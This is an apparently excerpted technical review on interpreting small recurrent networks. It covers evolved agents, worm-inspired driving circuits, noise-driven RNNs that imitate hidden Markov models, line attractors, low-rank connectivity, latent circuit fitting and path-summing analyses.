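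A larger worm model in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* yielded 108 successful networks from 300. Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer evolved agents to catch two falling objects. The best agent caught both in 99 percent of trials, but in only 20 percent of a rare type in which one object overtakes the other while the agent can't see both. Another agent caught both in 92 percent of all trials and 89 percent of the rare ones.

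### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

Engineers also built controllers based on the worm *C. elegans*. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) adapted a model of one of its neural circuits to simple robotic tasks. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) then steered a car with 19 control neurons in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. The whole system was much larger, because it included a convolutional network that reduced each camera image to 32 features.

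The control neurons have "liquid" time constants, which change with their input. In simplified form, a neuron's state x follows

dx/dt = g(e − x) + Σⱼ Gⱼ(eⱼ − x),

where g, e and eⱼ are constants and Gⱼ grows with the activity of neuron j. The neuron approaches its target at the rate g + ΣGⱼ. If input raises this total from 0.1 to 1, the time constant falls from 10 to 1.

In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the researchers could identify every cell's role in any driving decision, which was impossible with larger deep networks. Each neuron's layer gives it a broad role by design. Interneurons process the features, recurrently connected "command" neurons store the network's state, and a motor neuron produces the output.

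Finer roles have to be inferred from the neurons' activity. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) plotted each neuron's output along the car's path to see whether it changed between bends and straight sections. They also calculated the absolute correlation between each neuron's output and the road's curvature, and averaged it over all neurons. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks and networks of ordinary continuous-time neurons, and tested all of them in a driving simulator.

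| Neurons | Wiring | Average correlation, summer / winter | Crashes in summer with strong image noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 liquid | sparse, layered | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% |
| 19 liquid | full | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% |
| 19 ordinary | sparse, layered | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% |
| 64 ordinary | sparse, layered | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% |
| 64 ordinary | full | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% |

The activity of liquid neurons correlated with the road about equally well with full and sparse wiring, so by this measure they don't need a worm-like layout to be interpretable. The correlation also isn't closely related to driving quality, since the sparse network of 64 ordinary neurons had a fairly low correlation but the fewest crashes in this test.

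A high correlation is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular role. The networks were trained to output the road's curvature, so the activity of any neuron that relays this value will vary with the road. If 18 neurons carried copies of the curvature, each would have a perfect correlation, but none would have a distinct role and silencing one might change little. Farsang and colleagues did not silence neurons. A direct test of the roles would be to predict which bends the car would take badly without a given neuron, then silence that neuron.

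### Does a dynamical model explain?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an analysis like Beer's to explain behaviour. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a dynamical model explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism, and the relations between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts or activities. On their view, a model that only fits or predicts the behaviour describes it without explaining it. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that when an agent and its environment are tightly coupled, the coupled system can be the right unit of explanation. Unlike Barack and Krakauer's division, which concerns which features of a brain explain behaviour, this dispute is also about whether the explanation must be confined to the brain.

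The evolved catcher gives considerable support to Kaplan and Craver's argument. The axes of the first plot represent real quantities, but the winding bundles are not parts of a mechanism, and the plot doesn't show what causes them to unwind. The prediction of extra catches extended a trend Beer had already seen. Beer accepts that critics could call this level of analysis primarily descriptive, and argues that going beyond description requires breaking the system into components. The velocity map and the cut connection, however, do identify causes.

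The mechanism behind the catcher's behaviour also extends beyond its network. When Beer held objects still at a height of 50 units, the agent centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the reverse of what it normally does. The network therefore catches circles only as part of a loop with a falling object, and explaining why width matters requires knowing how the rays are spaced.

Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, provide even clearer evidence that the coupled system matters. They evolved an agent with two interneurons to both catch circles and balance a pole. During part of each task, the activity of its interneurons and motor neurons was almost identical, although the agent was tracking a circle with its outermost ray in one task and keeping a pole near the centre of its view in the other. An observer could not tell from this stretch of neural activity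 alone which task the agent was performing.

These results support Chemero and Silberstein on the unit of explanation, but they don't show that researchers can do without decomposition. Beer divided the coupled system twice, and each division answered a question left open at the previous level of analysis. Kaplan and Craver can accept this by including the body and the object in the mechanism. Beer also needed the dynamics to analyse the parts, because he used the trajectories to decide when to cut the connection. A permanent cut might have changed the earlier scans too.

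In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's study, Andy Clark praises the modelling and notes that such behaviours look, at least on the surface, like good candidates for traditional decomposition. The catcher's object is normally in view, so the study can't show whether the dynamical approach would do as well on tasks that depend on absent objects.

### What carries over to larger networks

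Complete portraits quickly become impractical as networks grow. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives general conditions for the parameter values at which fixed points appear, vanish or start to oscillate, but works them out in detail only for networks of one to four neurons. Every slope of the curve σ except the steepest occurs at two points, one on either side of its middle. In a network of n neurons, a boundary expressed in terms of the neurons' slopes can therefore correspond to as many as 2ⁿ boundaries in terms of their inputs, which is 16 for four neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

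Testing every combination of neurons becomes impractical for the same reason. Researchers can silence the catcher's five interneurons in 31 different combinations, but a network of 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion, so in larger networks they have to test selected groups of neurons or directions of activity.

Beer's velocity map is easier to scale up. Its axes are the object's height and horizontal position, so it stays two-dimensional however many neurons the network has. It requires an environment that a few numbers can describe, and a network that settles to one or a few fixed points for each input. Where neurons lag, as in the catcher, researchers must also check how far the actual motion departs from the map. Brief, well-timed cuts also work in large networks if researchers have a specific connection or direction to test.

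Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, show what happens to a complete portrait of a system's dynamics when the number of dimensions becomes infinite. They started from an existing model of a child on a swing, in which the child is a mass on a spring at the end of a rod. A single neural variable responds to how fast the spring extends and pushes the spring further. The system has five variables, and the researchers set its parameters rather than training it.

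When the strength A of the neural response was low, the swing came to rest. At higher values it swung steadily, and at still higher values it moved chaotically. The change from rest to steady swinging came from a Hopf bifurcation, where a fixed point loses stability and a limit cycle appears. The change to chaos came from a series of period doublings, in which the time the swing takes to repeat its motion repeatedly doubles until the motion no longer repeats.

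Pak and colleagues then spread the neural variable and the speed of extension along two lines of tissue, with activity diffusing between neighbouring points at a rate K. Each line has infinitely many points, and activity can change qualitatively at some but not others, so the researchers measured the frequencies in the swing's motion for many values of A and K instead of looking for bifurcations. The three kinds of behaviour were still recognisable, but with stronger diffusion, A had to be larger before the swing became active. Moving the point that controls the body towards the end of the line, where they held activity at zero, had a similar effect.

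Mathematicians study bifurcations in systems of this kind, but infinite dimensions make the analysis much harder. The frequency maps are a practical substitute that researchers could also use for large trained controllers. They show where behaviour changes but not which state lost stability, and a broad range of frequencies suggests chaos but doesn't prove it.

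## A noise-driven network explained at both levels

For the point mass, noise only made control less precise, but a network can also come to depend on noise. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks whose only input was noise, then explained their behavior through both the motion of the whole state and a small circuit. These networks generate output in an open loop and are not controllers, so applying the findings to controllers is an inference.

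### A process that jumps between states

A hidden Markov model is a random process that is always in one of a few states. At each step it emits an output and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are "hidden" because an observer sees only the outputs.

The simplest model that Torre and colleagues used has two states and three possible outputs:

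| State | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Chance of staying | Chance of switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

It alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 3s, with an occasional 2. The chance of switching states is 5 percent at every step, however long the current stay has lasted. Stays therefore last 20 steps on average but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 19.5 steps.

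The researchers also used chains of three to five states, a model in which each of three states can lead to any other, and a ring of four states.

### Turning noise into sequences

In the networks they analysed most closely, 150 units receive 100 independent random numbers at each step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The update and readout are

h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), y(t) = A h(t),

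where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The three numbers in y, called logits, set the probabilities of the three outputs, and a random draw then picks one. In training, a smooth version of the draw lets gradients pass through it.

The draw adds randomness but no memory. If the hidden state stayed constant, the network could emit 1s and 3s equally often, but its output would change at about half of all steps instead of roughly one in 15. To produce long runs, the hidden state has to store the current output, and the input noise has to make the hidden state jump.

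Training can't compare the output with a correct answer at each step, because there isn't one. Two runs of the same two-state model disagree about half the time, and a network that minimised its squared error would learn to output their average. Torre and colleagues instead compared whole batches of sequences, using a loss called the Sinkhorn divergence. It starts from optimal transport, which pairs generated sequences with target sequences so that the total distance is as small as possible. Exact pairing is slow to compute and unsuitable for gradient training, so a smoothed version, OT, allows each sequence to match several others in part. Smoothing has the side effect that a batch no longer matches itself at zero cost. The divergence described in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) corrects for this:

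S(α, β) = OT(α, β) − ½ OT(α, α) − ½ OT(β, β).

The researchers trained 150 networks of various sizes and kept those that converged. More noise inputs improved the match between generated and target sequences, while increasing the network size beyond 150 units helped little. In the networks chosen for analysis, generated sequences were nearly as close to the target sequences as two batches from the hidden Markov model were to each other. These networks also reproduced how often each output occurred, how often the output changed, and which output tended to follow which.

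A clock that switched state exactly every 20 steps would also pass those last three tests. The comparison of whole sequences can in principle detect such regularity, but a histogram of the time spent in a state before switching would check for it more directly.

### One fixed point and an orbit

An obvious design for such a network has one stable fixed point per state, and noise moves the activity between them. Recurrent networks can work in roughly this way. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks directly to a chosen vector field and noise level. Some of these networks moved between attractors in response to an input, and others cycled through several attractors in a set order on their own.

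By contrast, Torre and colleagues found that without noise, activity settled at a single fixed point from every random starting state. With noise, it kept moving in one direction around a closed orbit, lingering in two regions that favoured different outputs. The noise pushed the activity outward, and the recurrent weights pulled it back.

The architecture may explain why there was only one fixed point. The published update has no constant offset, and ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c, so if a nonzero state h were a fixed point, 2h and 3h would be too. Without input, a network of this form therefore cannot have an isolated attractor for each state, and we can infer little from their absence about what training favours.

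Because of the same property, making the noise c times as strong makes the whole trajectory c times as large. Very weak noise would therefore sustain a tiny copy of the same orbit, and the network would stay at the fixed point only if the noise were exactly zero. Torre and colleagues report that the orbit's radius grows linearly with the variance of the noise, for variances from 0.1 to 4. According to the published equation, the radius should grow linearly with the standard deviation, so raising the variance from 1 to 4 should double the radius, not quadruple it. Either the reported relation is approximate or the trained networks had offsets that the equation omits.

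The orbit appeared partway through training. At first the network had only its fixed point, then it briefly became unstable before the orbit formed. The loss fell in two stages, and the second drop coincided with this change.

Networks trained on longer chains used the same kind of orbit rather than adding a slow region for each extra state. Their readout was less closely aligned with the orbit's plane, which made the output probabilities less extreme. The network trained on the model with three fully connected states developed three orbits, each linking two slow regions.

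Clusters of activity that match hidden states can appear without training. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers to predict the outputs of four-state models, sorted their activity into four clusters and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. When the outputs made the state easy to infer, the error in these estimates was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. The transformers received the model's earlier outputs, which carry information about its state. But the recurrent networks received only noise, so their slow regions had to come from their own weights.

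### Clusters, kick-zones and transitions

Linearising around the single fixed point does not explain the jumps. Torre and colleagues therefore started many short runs from the same hidden state, each with different noise, and counted the steps until the most likely output changed. They called the average number of steps the residency time and used it to divide the orbit into three zones. They also counted how often the leading logit switched between rising and falling before the change.

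| Zone | Residency time (steps) | Reversals of the leading logit | Unstable directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster | more than 8 | 5 to 20 | almost none |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | about 2 to 4 | a few, the most of any zone |
| Transition | less than 2 | fewer than 1 | fewer than in the kick-zone |

The Jacobian provides further evidence that kick-zones are special. Residency time alone could not establish this, because any gradual path to a switch passes through states that are close to a switch. A ReLU unit passes on small changes in full when active and not at all when silent, so the Jacobian is W with the rows of the silent units set to zero. Almost all small deviations shrink in the clusters, but in the kick-zones a few grow and carry the state away from the cluster.

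To count unstable directions, the researchers converted each eigenvalue λ to a form in which a negative real part means stability. The formula printed in their appendix, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), has the wrong sign, since it turns the stable eigenvalue 0.5 into 3. This is probably a misprint, because if they had used that formula in the analysis, the clusters, where the state lingers, would have come out as the unstable regions.

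Another test showed that noise affects when a jump between clusters begins but has little influence on its course. The researchers started 30 runs from the same hidden state and gave them identical, partly different or completely different noise. Runs that began in a cluster spread apart when their noise differed, and some jumped while others stayed. Runs that began in a transition remained close together and reached the next cluster.

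### The neurons that start a jump

In the network trained on the two-state model, Torre and colleagues found six "kick neurons", in two groups of three. Each group starts jumps in one direction. The total input to its neurons is strongly negative in the cluster that the jump leaves, near zero in the kick-zone, and positive during the transition, so they begin to fire as the jump begins.

The weights suggest how this happens. The three kick neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, are connected in the same way. Each also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other. The researchers call these the noise-integrating populations because they accumulate random input until it brings a group of kick neurons to its threshold.

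The threshold turns zero-mean noise into a push in one direction. If a neuron's average input is at the threshold and the noise has standard deviation σ, its average output is 0.4σ, because ReLU removes the negative half of the fluctuations. If the average input is two standard deviations below the threshold, the average output is only 0.0085σ. Noise therefore hardly affects a kick neuron deep inside a cluster but affects it considerably in the kick-zone.

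A toy example shows how the kick neurons affect the eigenvalues. Suppose each of three neurons excites the other two with a weight of 0.6. When all three are active, a deviation they share grows by 20 percent per step, because each neuron receives 0.6 times the deviation from each of the other two. When only two are active, a shared deviation shrinks to 60 percent of its size per step. The unstable direction therefore appears when the third neuron crosses its threshold. The kick neurons in the real network interact with many other units, but they also add their rows to the Jacobian when they start to fire, which can make it unstable.

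To test the circuit, the researchers multiplied the activity of a kick group, or the noise reaching its integrating population, by 0 or 2. They compared each altered run over 60 steps with a normal run that had the same starting state and noise.

| Intervention | Effect on the trajectory | Eigenvalue pairs linked to the orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence the kick neurons | stays in its cluster | disappear |
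| Remove the noise to their integrating population | stays in its cluster | disappear |
| Double either one | jumps past the other cluster | unchanged in number |
| Alter neurons outside the integrating populations | still switches | – |

Sixty steps is a reasonable length for the test, because the two-state model would stay in one state that long only about 5 percent of the time. But the published results are mainly example trajectories and eigenvalue counts, which don't show how reliably the interventions work. Counting switches over many long runs would measure that reliability.

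The experiments support the claim that kick neurons are necessary for a jump, but not that they are sufficient. Doubling the activity of a silent neuron leaves it at zero, so this intervention can strengthen a jump that has begun but cannot start one. To test sufficiency, one could switch on the three neurons for a step or two while the network is deep inside a cluster and check whether it jumps.

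### How the two accounts fit together

Jumps can happen in the kick-zone, the part of the orbit where the kick neurons are close enough to their threshold for a small fluctuation to turn them on. The kick circuit then causes the jump. Silencing the kick neurons removes both the jump and the eigenvalues associated with the orbit, which links the orbit and circuit descriptions to the same mechanism.

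A noise-free phase portrait would show the network settling into the same resting state wherever it started. It would not show the orbit, the two slow regions, or any way to move between them, so an analyst might reasonably conclude that the network could not hold one output for 20 steps.

Ablation could identify the six kick neurons, but a list of them would not show that they matter mostly in one part of the orbit, or that a jump usually finishes on its own once it has started. The list also would not explain how a network can imitate a five-state chain without five slow regions, because that depends on the angle between the readout and the orbit.

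### Stochastic resonance

Torre and colleagues describe the mechanism as a kind of stochastic resonance. *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) uses this term for cases in which more noise improves the detection or transmission of a signal. In the classic case, a regular signal is too weak to cross a threshold alone. Moderate noise lifts it across, mostly near its peaks, while strong noise causes crossings at any time.

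The networks receive no external signal, so the researchers compare them with *self-induced* stochastic resonance, in which noise produces a rhythm by itself. *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (Zhu and Nakao, 2021) analyses this effect in the FitzHugh–Nagumo nerve-cell model. As the model's slow variable changes, it lowers a barrier that the fast variable must cross. The average wait for noise to carry the fast variable across grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. With a noise strength of 0.1, lowering the barrier from 1 to 0.5 makes the wait about 150 times shorter. Crossings therefore happen at nearly the same point in every cycle, and the rhythm is almost regular.

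In the recurrent networks, the noise-integrating populations play the slow role and the kick neurons play the fast one. The comparison is useful for understanding these roles but less useful for understanding the timing. A network that accurately imitates the two-state model can't switch states at regular intervals, because the time it spends in a state must have a standard deviation about equal to its mean.

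Stronger noise makes jumps happen earlier in Zhu and Nakao's model, which shrinks the orbit and shortens the cycle, but it enlarges the orbit in the recurrent networks. Torre and colleagues suggest that the variance of the noise helps to set the period, but their published equation implies otherwise. If stronger noise multiplies every logit by the same factor, the most likely output still changes at the same steps, and the final draw just picks that output more often. Counting changes in the most likely output at several noise levels would settle the question.

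### From a generator to a controller

The researchers acknowledge that their target hidden Markov models were all simple, with symmetric transitions and two or three main outputs, whereas animal behaviour is usually less symmetric and more varied. They mention preliminary analyses of natural behaviour that suggest the same mechanism. They also note that training converged less consistently as the number of states increased, and they used shorter sequences to help it converge.

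The more serious limitation for controllers is that these networks run in open loop, with noise input that does not depend on their outputs. In a controller, the observations that follow a jump might return the hidden state to its previous region or keep it in the new one. The kick neurons might be unnecessary if the environment could start the jump, or ineffective if feedback cancelled it.

*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) provides direct closed-loop evidence of a milder version of the problem with noise-free portraits. Eckstein and Srinivasan trained a network to steer a particle through a maze and pause at certain points. The network received the particle's position and set its velocity, while noise entered each unit before its activation function. The trained network steered best with about as much internal noise as in training. Without noise, its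 errors grew because its outputs became systematically biased.

In simpler networks that computed a mathematical function, Eckstein and Srinivasan traced this bias to fixed points that moved when the noise was removed. The cause is again the threshold, which makes a unit's average output depend on the strength of the noise. Passing the shift in the fixed points through the readout approximately predicted the errors. Networks trained with noise added after the activation function worked best without noise. The researchers distinguish the effect from stochastic resonance because the networks have adapted to the noise level used in training, and the noise does not help them detect anything. A phase portrait drawn without that noise can therefore misplace a controller's resting states, even when it shows the right number of them.

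The residency-time method could be applied to controllers if each run restarts the environment as well as the network. For the plume tracker, a researcher could save the state of both during flight, continue from it many times with different random puffs of odour, and count the steps until the agent begins to search. States from which this time varies widely would correspond to clusters, and states from which the search always follows quickly would correspond to transitions. The first units to try silencing would be those whose activity changes most sharply between the two.

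## Deriving the dynamics from the connection weights

Torre and colleagues had to run their network to find its orbit, but for some networks researchers can calculate the hidden state's motion directly from the weights. Most of this work concerns networks that make decisions about signals they cannot influence.

### Choosing which signal to add up

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) introduced the standard example in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys watched moving coloured dots and reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. At each step, the network receives one noisy number for motion, one for colour, and a steady contextual input indicating which one matters. At the end, it should output +1 or −1, depending on which choice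 the relevant signal favours. The network has to ignore the other signal and add up the relevant one over time, because each reading is noisy.

The researchers searched for fixed points with the two sensory inputs switched off. In each context, the points lay close to a line, with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each choice. Everywhere on the line, one eigenvalue was near zero and the others were strongly negative. The model works in continuous time, so a zero eigenvalue means no movement. The state therefore returns quickly to the line if pushed off, but stays where it is along the line. This is a line attractor, and position along it stores the accumulated evidence.

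In this network, a brief pulse of motion evidence pushes the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The contextual input therefore neither blocks the irrelevant signal nor turns it so that it no longer pushes along the line. The difference arises afterwards, while the state relaxes back to the line. This relaxation adds to the effect of a relevant pulse and cancels the effect of an irrelevant one.

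A system with two variables can do the same. Let p be the position along the line and q the distance from it. A motion pulse adds 1 to both, while a colour pulse adds 1 to p and subtracts 1 from q. In the motion context, suppose

dp/dt = q, dq/dt = −q.

As q decays, p gains exactly what q loses, so p + q stays constant. A motion pulse moves the state to (1, 1), and it then relaxes to (2, 0). A colour pulse moves the state to (1, −1), and it then relaxes back to (0, 0). If the first equation changes to dp/dt = −q in the colour context, the state relaxes to (2, 0) after a colour pulse and back to (0, 0) after a motion pulse.

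The constant sum p + q is the dot product of the state with the vector (1, 1), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, s. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* gives the general result that a pulse i eventually moves the state along the line by s · i. The trained network has the same weights in both contexts, but the contextual input changes the units' activity and therefore the Jacobian, which determines s.

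Recordings from monkeys have not settled whether the brain works this way, because context could change s, or it could change the input i before it reaches the recorded area. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted a model of each kind to the monkey recordings, and the two performed equally well. This ambiguity does not arise in the artificial network, because the researchers know that context leaves the sensory inputs unchanged.

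### Lines that are almost still

An exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and almost any change in the weights destroys it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other. With w as the strength of the inhibition, their example is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁).

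If w = 1, every pair of nonnegative activities that sums to 1 is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. The difference D = x₁ − x₂ can then store any value from −1 to 1. For other values of w, D changes at the rate −(1 − w)D while both units are active. The table shows what happens to a stored value of 0.5.

| w | Fixed points | D after 10 time units | D after 500 time units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
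| 0.99 | one stable point | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 1 | a line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | two stable points and a saddle | 0.55 | 1 |

A change of 1 percent in the weights gives a completely different phase portrait, but the memory is still usable for a while.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this is the general rule. Suppose a smooth system has a bounded line, ring or surface of fixed points to which nearby states quickly return. After any sufficiently small change to the system, a line, ring or surface of the same shape remains close by. It still attracts nearby states, but the state now drifts slowly along it, which is why it is called a slow manifold. If the maximum drift speed is v, the average memory error after time t is at most vt. With w = 0.99, D drifts at no more than about 0.01 per time unit, so the bound after 10 units is 0.1. The actual average error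 is about 0.05 for starting values spread evenly from −1 to 1.

They also trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle or to track a heading by adding up angular velocity. The solutions had slow manifolds with the same shape as the remembered quantity. Most were rings on which stable points and saddles alternated, and a few contained slow cycles instead. In the heading task, the memory error stayed within the bound over the 256 steps used in training. Over much longer times, the state drifted to the nearest stable point. Some rings had far fewer stable points than others, so networks that had performed equally well could later have very different errors.

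Two controllers can therefore behave alike throughout an episode even if their phase portraits have different numbers of fixed points. This is another reason to be cautious about comparisons like the one between walking robots, where the less robust network had more saddles. If the episode is short, the speed of the drift between the points matters more than their number. But the theorem gives no threshold for how small a change has to be, so researchers still have to measure the drift in each network.

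### Reducing a weight matrix to one number

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out how to predict a network's motion when its weights combine a random part with a simple, low-rank part. The simplest case has rank one and no random part:

W = m nᵀ/N.

Here m and n are lists of N numbers, and the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N. Take a network with no input that follows h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t)), and define

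κ(t) = nᵀh(t)/N.

The total input to unit i is then mᵢκ(t), which gives

hᵢ(t+1) = tanh(mᵢ κ(t))

κ(t+1) = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢ κ(t)).

The second equation contains only κ, so κ alone determines what the network does next. The slope of the equation at κ = 0 is the overlap mᵀn/N. If the overlap is above 1, κ = 0 is unstable. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic find the same threshold in their continuous-time networks, which have two opposite stable states when the overlap exceeds it.

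If every mᵢ is 1 and every nᵢ is 2, all units have the same activity h after one step, and κ = 2h. The first equation becomes h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), which is the equation for the one-unit memory. A network of 100 or 100,000 such units has the same two memories, at 0.96 and −0.96.

Many other weight matrices produce this flow. Here are three for a network of 100 units:

| m and n | Weights | Rule for κ(t+1) |
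| --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 and n = 2 for all units | all 0.02 | 2 tanh κ(t) |
| m = 1 for all units; n = 4 for half of them and 0 for the rest | 0.04 from half the units, 0 from the rest | 2 tanh κ(t) |
| m = 1 and n = 2 for half the units; m = −1 and n = −2 for the rest | half 0.02, half −0.02 | 2 tanh κ(t) |

Each unit has the same activity in the first two networks at every step once κ is the same, so a complete recording could not distinguish the networks, but silencing units could. In the first network, silencing any 50 units halves the overlap to 1, and the memory slowly fades. In the second, silencing the 50 units with n = 4 erases the memory in one step, while silencing the other 50 leaves it unchanged.

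The weights do not even need to have rank one. When all units are equally active, only the total weight arriving at each unit matters, so any matrix whose rows each add up to 2 produces the same dynamics. But such networks can behave differently when their units are unequal. Consider two networks of two units. In one, all four weights are 1. In the other, each unit excites itself with weight 3 and inhibits the other with weight −1. Both follow tanh(2h) as long as their units are equal. If the units start at 0.1 and −0.1, however, the first network goes straight to zero, whereas the second settles near 1 and −1. This state and its mirror image are two extra memories that a portrait restricted to equal activities would miss.

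A phase portrait is therefore poor evidence for a claim about a particular connection, such as "the connection from unit 7 to unit 12 holds the memory". That connection is one of 10,000 equal ones in the uniform network, so removing it would hardly matter, and it might not exist in the second network in the table. The analysis supports a claim about the overlap between two patterns of weights, not about individual units.

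Properties of the connection weights that don't affect a network's current behaviour can still affect later training. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied rank-one linear networks in which four overlaps determine the response to any input, as in the point-mass controller. They constructed two networks with the same four overlaps but different values of other quantities, including the length of one weight vector. The networks' activity and outputs were indistinguishable, even with noisy input. When both were trained further on the same task, only one network's loss stalled on a plateau. Ger and Barak show that six such quantities, together with the four overlaps, predict the whole course of learning in these networks.

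Adding random weights makes the units' activities more varied and weakens the activity along m. If the random weights are strong enough, the network becomes chaotic. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also designed a rank-two network that performs a version of the task with two signals and a context. Their design shows that two pairs of vectors are enough for this task, but not that ordinary training produces such a simple solution.

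### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Networks trained without restrictions usually have full-rank weights. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a way to look for a small circuit inside them. They trained networks of 50 units to judge motion or colour according to context, then modelled the activity y of the units with a circuit of eight nodes, x:

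y ≈ Qx, dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w x + w_in u).

Here u is the input to the network, and w contains the connections between the nodes. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents one node. These patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The nodes represent the two contexts, two directions of motion, two colours and two choices. An optimiser adjusts Q and the circuit's weights to match the network's activity and outputs, without using the network's own weights.

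For the network described in most detail, the circuit explained 96 percent of the variance in activity on new trials. Its connections were easy to interpret. Evidence nodes excited the matching choice, and each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant evidence.

If the fit were perfect, QᵀWQ would equal w, where W is the large network's recurrent weight matrix. Each entry of QᵀWQ measures how strongly one pattern drives another. These entries had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections in w. The fit did not use W, so this is good evidence that the circuit exists in the large network's weights.

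The equation also shows how to change one connection of the small circuit by adjusting the weights of the large network. Adding δ qᵢqⱼᵀ to W changes the connection from node j to node i by δ, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the columns of Q for those nodes. Because the columns of Q are orthogonal, no other entry of QᵀWQ changes. This usually changes many weights in W, each by a small amount.

Langdon and Engel used this to test two predictions. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should make colour influence the choice when only motion matters. Weakening the excitation from the "red" node to the "right" node should make rightward choices less frequent when colour matters. Both changes had the predicted effects in the large network. The agreement is qualitative, but it is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the circuit correctly predicted how the network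 would behave after its weights were changed.

The suppression of irrelevant evidence seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, who found such evidence at nearly full strength. But Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their networks, and consider them a local, linear description of the same inhibitory circuit. The apparent conflict comes partly from the direction along which the evidence is measured. A linear decoder recovered irrelevant motion from the network almost undiminished, but stimulating the units along the decoder's direction hardly affected choices. Equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion direction shifted them.

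A circuit fitted to the monkey recordings also showed suppression, but its patterns explained only 11 percent of the total variance in one animal and 7 percent in the other. The researchers could not test the circuit by changing the monkeys' synapses, but irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on error trials, as the circuit predicted.

The method works best when researchers already know which variables matter. Here they could give every node an input or an output, but for a plume tracker or a walking robot they would also have to guess what the network stores between input and output.

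### Adding up paths

Another way to derive a network's function from its weights is to add up the strengths of all the routes a signal can take. Suppose an input unit feeds a memory unit with weight 1, and the memory unit feeds itself with weight 0.5 and an output unit with weight 1. The input and output units have no direct connection. A signal can reach the output in two steps with strength 1, in three steps with strength 0.5, in four with strength 0.25, and so on. These strengths add up to 2.

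For larger networks, matrix powers do the bookkeeping. If A contains all the weights, each entry of Aᵏ gives the combined strength of all k-step paths from one unit to another. Their sum over all lengths is called the resolvent:

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹.

In the three-unit example, its entry from input to output is 2, although the corresponding entry of A is zero. The length of a path also indicates how old the input is when it reaches the output. A two-step path carries the latest input, and each extra step means the input is one time step older.

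In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) applied this idea to networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The inputs were split into four groups, and each group supplied noisy readings of its mean for five time steps. The networks had to report the means, or their differences, running sums or products. The researchers added up the paths of two to six steps, the only lengths that matter in a five-step task, and compared the result with the ideal map from inputs to outputs.

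| Task | Correlation of summed paths with the ideal map | Correlation of recurrent weights alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

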